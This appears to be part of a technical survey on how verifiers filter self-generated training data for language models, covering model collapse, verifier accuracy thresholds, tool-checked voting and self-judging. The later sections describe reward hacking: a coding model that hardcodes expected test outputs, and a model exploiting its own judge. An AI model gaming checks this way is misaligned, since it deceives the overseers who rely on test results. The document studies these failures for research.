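Gaps in a check are sometimes easy to close. Whole-number test points can't distinguish $x$ from $x + \sin(\pi x)$, but a few random points can. A proof checker offers the strongest guarantee, but it can't detect a bad translation of the problem into formal language. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers. If the translation doesn't account for this, the resulting theorem may be easy to prove but not address the original problem.

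Existing text can also serve as a check. He and colleagues describe RPT, which rewards a model for correctly predicting the next token of a document, and Nemotron-CrossThink, which turns questions and answers from the web into multiple-choice problems. Both compare the model's output with what somebody wrote, so the check doesn't depend on the model's own assessment of its answers. But a document can be false, and a model that predicts a false document perfectly still earns the full reward.

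### Model collapse is a different problem

Filtering also matters to researchers concerned about model collapse, a decline in quality when models train on data that earlier models generated. Shumailov and colleagues drew attention to it in 2023 and 2024 with studies of what happens when this continues over several generations. Model collapse is different from the collapse discussed in earlier sections, in which a model gives the same answer to everything.

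Confirmation bias requires wrong labels, but model collapse can occur even if every generated example is correct. Suppose 1% of the sentences a model writes use a certain rare word, and the next model trains on 100 of those sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the word. If so, the next model never learns it, and neither do later models trained only on that model's output. Over many generations of models, rare words and unusual cases disappear one by one.

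A check for correctness doesn't protect rare examples. It accepts a sentence with a rare word only if the model generates one. New human-written data can supply sentences that the model never generates.

The two problems overlap when the generated data consists of answers to questions. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) uses "model collapse" in the broader sense, which includes the damage from wrong answers. In its experiments on matrix calculations and news summaries, models trained only on unfiltered output did worse than the model that generated it, and adding more generated data didn't help.

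### How good a verifier has to be

Feng and colleagues also prove how accurate a check must be in a simplified setting with two equally common classes, a linear classifier and unlimited data. In the notation of the filter formula, a classifier trained on the accepted labels matches the best possible one if the error rate of the original labels satisfies

$$1-p < \frac{1}{1+f/t}$$

Rearranging gives $pt > (1-p)f$, so more than half of the accepted labels must be right. If fewer than half are right, the classifier learns the opposite of the true labels.

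With 60% of the original labels wrong, unfiltered training ends with every class reversed. The weak check above, with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.5$, raises the tolerable error rate from 50% to 64%, just enough to cover this case. Only 55% of the labels it accepts are right, but with unlimited data that majority is enough for the model to learn the correct classes. The better check, with $f = 0.05$, raises the tolerable error rate to 95%.

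These thresholds are too optimistic for practical use. A small majority of correct labels may help little when data is limited. The condition also uses only average acceptance rates and covers only one round of training. The check with the blind spot easily meets it at the start, when 74% of the accepted labels are right, but fails it later, when fewer than half are.

Feng and colleagues calculated the threshold for several verifiers in their two practical tasks and found that it correlated strongly with the final model's performance. It also explained why Llama-3 was worse than the older Llama-2 at selecting Llama-2's news summaries for training. A judge's value as a filter depends on how often it accepts good and bad examples of the particular output it has to judge, so a more capable or more independent judge is not always better.

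*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies the process over many rounds for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relation to data. The verifier has its own estimate of the relation, which may be biased, and rejects generated data that fits it badly. At first, this filtering can improve the model by removing noise, depending on how many examples are generated, how biased the verifier is and how strictly it selects. Over many rounds, the model converges to the verifier's estimate, including its errors.

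Suppose the true slope is 10, the model's first estimate is 8 and the verifier's estimate is 10.5. If each round brings the model halfway to the verifier's value, its estimates are 8, 9.25, 9.88, 10.19 and 10.34. The error falls from 2 to 0.12, then grows toward 0.5. The model still ends up much closer to the true slope than it started, but stopping after two rounds would have been better, and no one could tell that from the verifier's scores.

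### The gap between generating and verifying

A model's own judgment can sometimes work as a filter too. Song and colleagues studied this in 2024 using the generation-verification gap, which is how much a model improves by using its own scores to select among its answers. In the filter formula, the gap is the accuracy of the selected answers minus $p$. With $p = 40\%$, it is 52 points for the good check above, 15 points for the weak one and zero for a judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Song and colleagues report that a version of the gap grows with the amount of computation used in pretraining.

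The gap can also be zero or slightly negative, as Feng and colleagues found with a transformer trained on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. (Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space.) They had it produce up to 50 candidate answers per matrix and compared the candidate it considered most probable with the most accurate one:

| Allowed error | Single answer | Model's choice among 50 | Best of the 50 |
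|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 66.9% | 65.9% | 90.4% |
| 1% | 20.2% | 19.2% | 60.4% |
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 22.9% |

The model often generated a good answer, but the answer's probability didn't distinguish it from worse ones. At an allowed error of 1%, selecting answers with a perfect external check would have tripled the model's accuracy, while selecting the most probable answer lowered it by a point. Training the model on its most probable answers would therefore have captured none of the possible improvement.

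The probability a model assigns to its answer is a crude check on whether the answer is correct. The model can reread its solution instead, but it may need the same knowledge to check the solution as to produce it. *T1* reports that small language models are poor at checking numerical calculations and facts, even after training on the verdicts of larger models. Handing those steps to tools such as a code interpreter made their verification more useful.

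### Tool-checked voting

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* combines a code interpreter with majority voting. Another language model, the verifier, reads the problem and each rollout and writes a short Python program to recompute the answer. If the program's result matches the rollout's answer, that rollout gets five votes instead of one. The rest of training is unchanged.

This can overturn a wrong majority. In the earlier example, a wrong answer has 40% of the votes and the correct one has 30%. If the check confirms 90% of the correct rollouts, the correct rollouts average 4.6 votes each, and the correct answer should win as long as the check confirms fewer than 61% of the wrong ones. If it confirms only half of the correct rollouts, that limit falls to 31%.

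The method improved the average accuracy of all five models tested by 1.5 to 2.9 points over plain voting. The paper argues that harder problems need longer calculations, in which more errors accumulate, so a check should have more to correct there. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the results at the five difficulty levels of MATH-500 partly bear this out:

| Difficulty | Majority vote | Tool-checked vote | Gain in points |
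|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 95.2% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 88.0% | 88.2% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 85.0% | 87.3% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 69.7% | 72.0% | 2.3 |
| 5 | 47.0% | 49.0% | 2.0 |

The gain is tiny on easy problems, where the majority is nearly always right. From level 3 on, the gain in percentage points stays about the same. A check can't help if no rollout contains the correct answer, which probably happens more often on the hardest problems. The paper's claim that gains keep growing with difficulty holds only for relative gains, which look larger when the starting accuracy is low. The headline gain of 31.6% is also relative. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8%, or 1.5 problems out of 30.

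Code execution accounted for only half of that rise. A verifier of the same size that judged the rollouts without running code gave an accuracy of 18.3%. The difference of 2.5 points is less than one problem, but a larger verifier also did better with code (21.7%) than without it (20.0%). When the policy could run code in its own rollouts and the vote counted the results, it did worse than with plain voting. The paper suggests that this mixed coding errors with reasoning errors.

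Checking each rollout takes extra computation but can reduce the number of rollouts needed. On AIME 2024, 16 checked rollouts gave better results than 64 unchecked ones. Even if every rollout and check had reached its maximum length, the 16 checked rollouts would have generated about a third as many tokens as the 64 unchecked ones.

The interpreter runs whatever program the verifier writes, so the check is only as independent as the verifier. A verifier with 0.5 billion parameters was instructed to recompute the answer, but it often copied the rollout's final answer into a print command. Such a program agrees with the rollout even when the rollout is wrong. Other programs had syntax errors and didn't run. With this verifier, a small Qwen model averaged 14.3% accuracy, compared with 15.7% under plain voting.

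Imperfect checks are also a reason to leave unconfirmed rollouts in the vote. Giving each confirmed rollout five votes worked better than giving it ten or discarding all the unconfirmed ones.

### How external is self-verification?

He and colleagues tested a check that doesn't run any code. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 97 from 25, 4 and 3. Finding $25 \times 4 - 3$ takes some search, but checking it takes two operations. They trained two Qwen3 base models on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote a solution, then judged in response to a second prompt whether the solution used every number exactly once and reached the target, and this judgment was the reward.

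Both models became more accurate with this reward than with the trajectory-level entropy reward, and their true success rate kept rising. He et al. present the experiment as a case study of external rewards, but by the definition used here the reward is internal, because the model being trained judges its own answers and each update can change its judgment. The experiment shows that self-judging can work when the check is short and explicit.

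The model did find ways to exploit its own judge. Reward accuracy, the share of verdicts that matched the truth, dropped around step 200, then recovered and settled above 50%. He and colleagues take the recovery as a sign that the model was really learning to solve the puzzles. The rising true success rate supports this, but the recovery is weak evidence about the judge. If a judge accepts every solution, its reward accuracy equals the model's success rate, so it rises as the model improves.

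The quality of the judge also depended on earlier training. Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved with only one of two verification prompts. The version trained to follow instructions improved with both, from just over 60% accuracy to over 80%.

On Countdown, a few lines of code can evaluate the expression, so there is no need to rely on the model's verdict. He and colleagues used such a program as an external verifier in the comparison runs with true rewards. It requires no human labels.

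### Flawed tests and wrong reasoning

An external check can become less reliable as a model improves, even if the check stays the same, because the model's answers change. A test suite may catch every mistake that a weak model makes but miss a strong model's subtler ones. The false-acceptance rate $f$ depends on both the check and the answers, so a rate measured at the start of training may underestimate the later rate. He and colleagues argue that external checks stay equally reliable, since a compiler doesn't get worse, but this doesn't account for the change in answers.

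Scattered errors in a test suite may largely cancel in a big batch, as Wilson and colleagues found for majority votes, but recurring errors don't. For example, if a program compares answers as text and the reference is "1/2", it rejects "0.5" every time, and the model learns to avoid decimals. That habit is harmless, but if a test suite never includes an empty list, a model can just as reliably learn to write programs that crash on one.

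Even random errors do harm when there are enough of them. Rahman and colleagues replaced the reference answers for up to 90% of the training problems with wrong ones. Test performance declined when at least half the answers were wrong, both for a Llama model on mathematics and a Qwen model on graph problems. The Llama model's training reward hardly changed with the share of wrong answers, which suggests that the model memorized whatever answers it received. A rising reward is therefore weak evidence that the reference answers are correct, even when they come from outside the model.

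A solution can also reach the correct final answer through bad reasoning. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess passes a quarter of the time. If 40% of the solutions have valid reasoning and the rest amount to guesses, only about 73% of those that pass are valid, even with a perfect answer key. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a random guess passes one time in a thousand, so the filter removes nearly all guesses.

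Memorization gets around this protection. Rahman and colleagues trained models on only eight problems with correct reference answers, and compared how soon the training reward stopped rising with how much accuracy on MATH-500 had improved by then:

| Model | Steps until the reward leveled off | Gain on MATH-500 in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 |
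| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 |

The Llama model reached its highest reward first and gained least on the test. Rahman and colleagues found that models that level off this quickly tend to reach correct answers through reasoning that doesn't support them. The variety of their answers didn't reveal the problem, since Llama's stayed more varied than Qwen's. The models also differ in size and earlier training, so the table can't show that unsupported reasoning caused the smaller gain. It does show that a perfect check on final answers doesn't guarantee that a model has learned a general method.

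### Models that exploit the check

Training favors answers that pass the check. Suppose a coding model occasionally writes a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected outputs, which always passes. If genuine attempts pass 39% of the time, each round of filtering multiplies the odds of this shortcut by 2.6. On a hard task where only 1% of genuine attempts pass, it multiplies them by 100. Exploits therefore spread fastest on hard tasks, where the model has the most to learn.

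Hidden or randomly generated tests make this shortcut much harder. A proof checker leaves even less room for shortcuts, because the model can benefit from a valid proof of the wrong statement only if the training problems contain wrong statements. When the model also writes the problems, as in Absolute Zero, the checker can verify each solution but not whether the problem was worth solving, as CompassPlay's near-copies of old theorems showed.

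### Fields without a cheap check

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* names creative writing, open-ended questions and complex AI agent tasks as areas where several outcomes can be valid and their quality depends on context or long-term effects. No program can decide whether an essay is good. Software can inspect the result of some agent tasks, such as a changed file or a completed booking, but the result may not show whether the agent caused damage along the way.

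Trained reward models and language-model judges can provide feedback in these areas, but their scores only approximate what people want. Asking people directly becomes expensive as solutions get longer. On problems near the limit of human expertise, experts may need a model's help to find errors, which makes their verdicts less independent. The survey also warns that models, judges and task generators can adapt to one another while performance on independent measures stagnates or declines.

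People can still audit a random sample of the answers that pass. If careful readers find 20 errors in 100 accepted answers, about 80% of the accepted answers are right, and this estimate doesn't require knowing $p$, $t$ or $f$ separately. Audits need to be repeated because accuracy can fall in later rounds. In the example with the blind spot, auditors would find 76% of the model's answers right after the second round and 33% after the twentieth.
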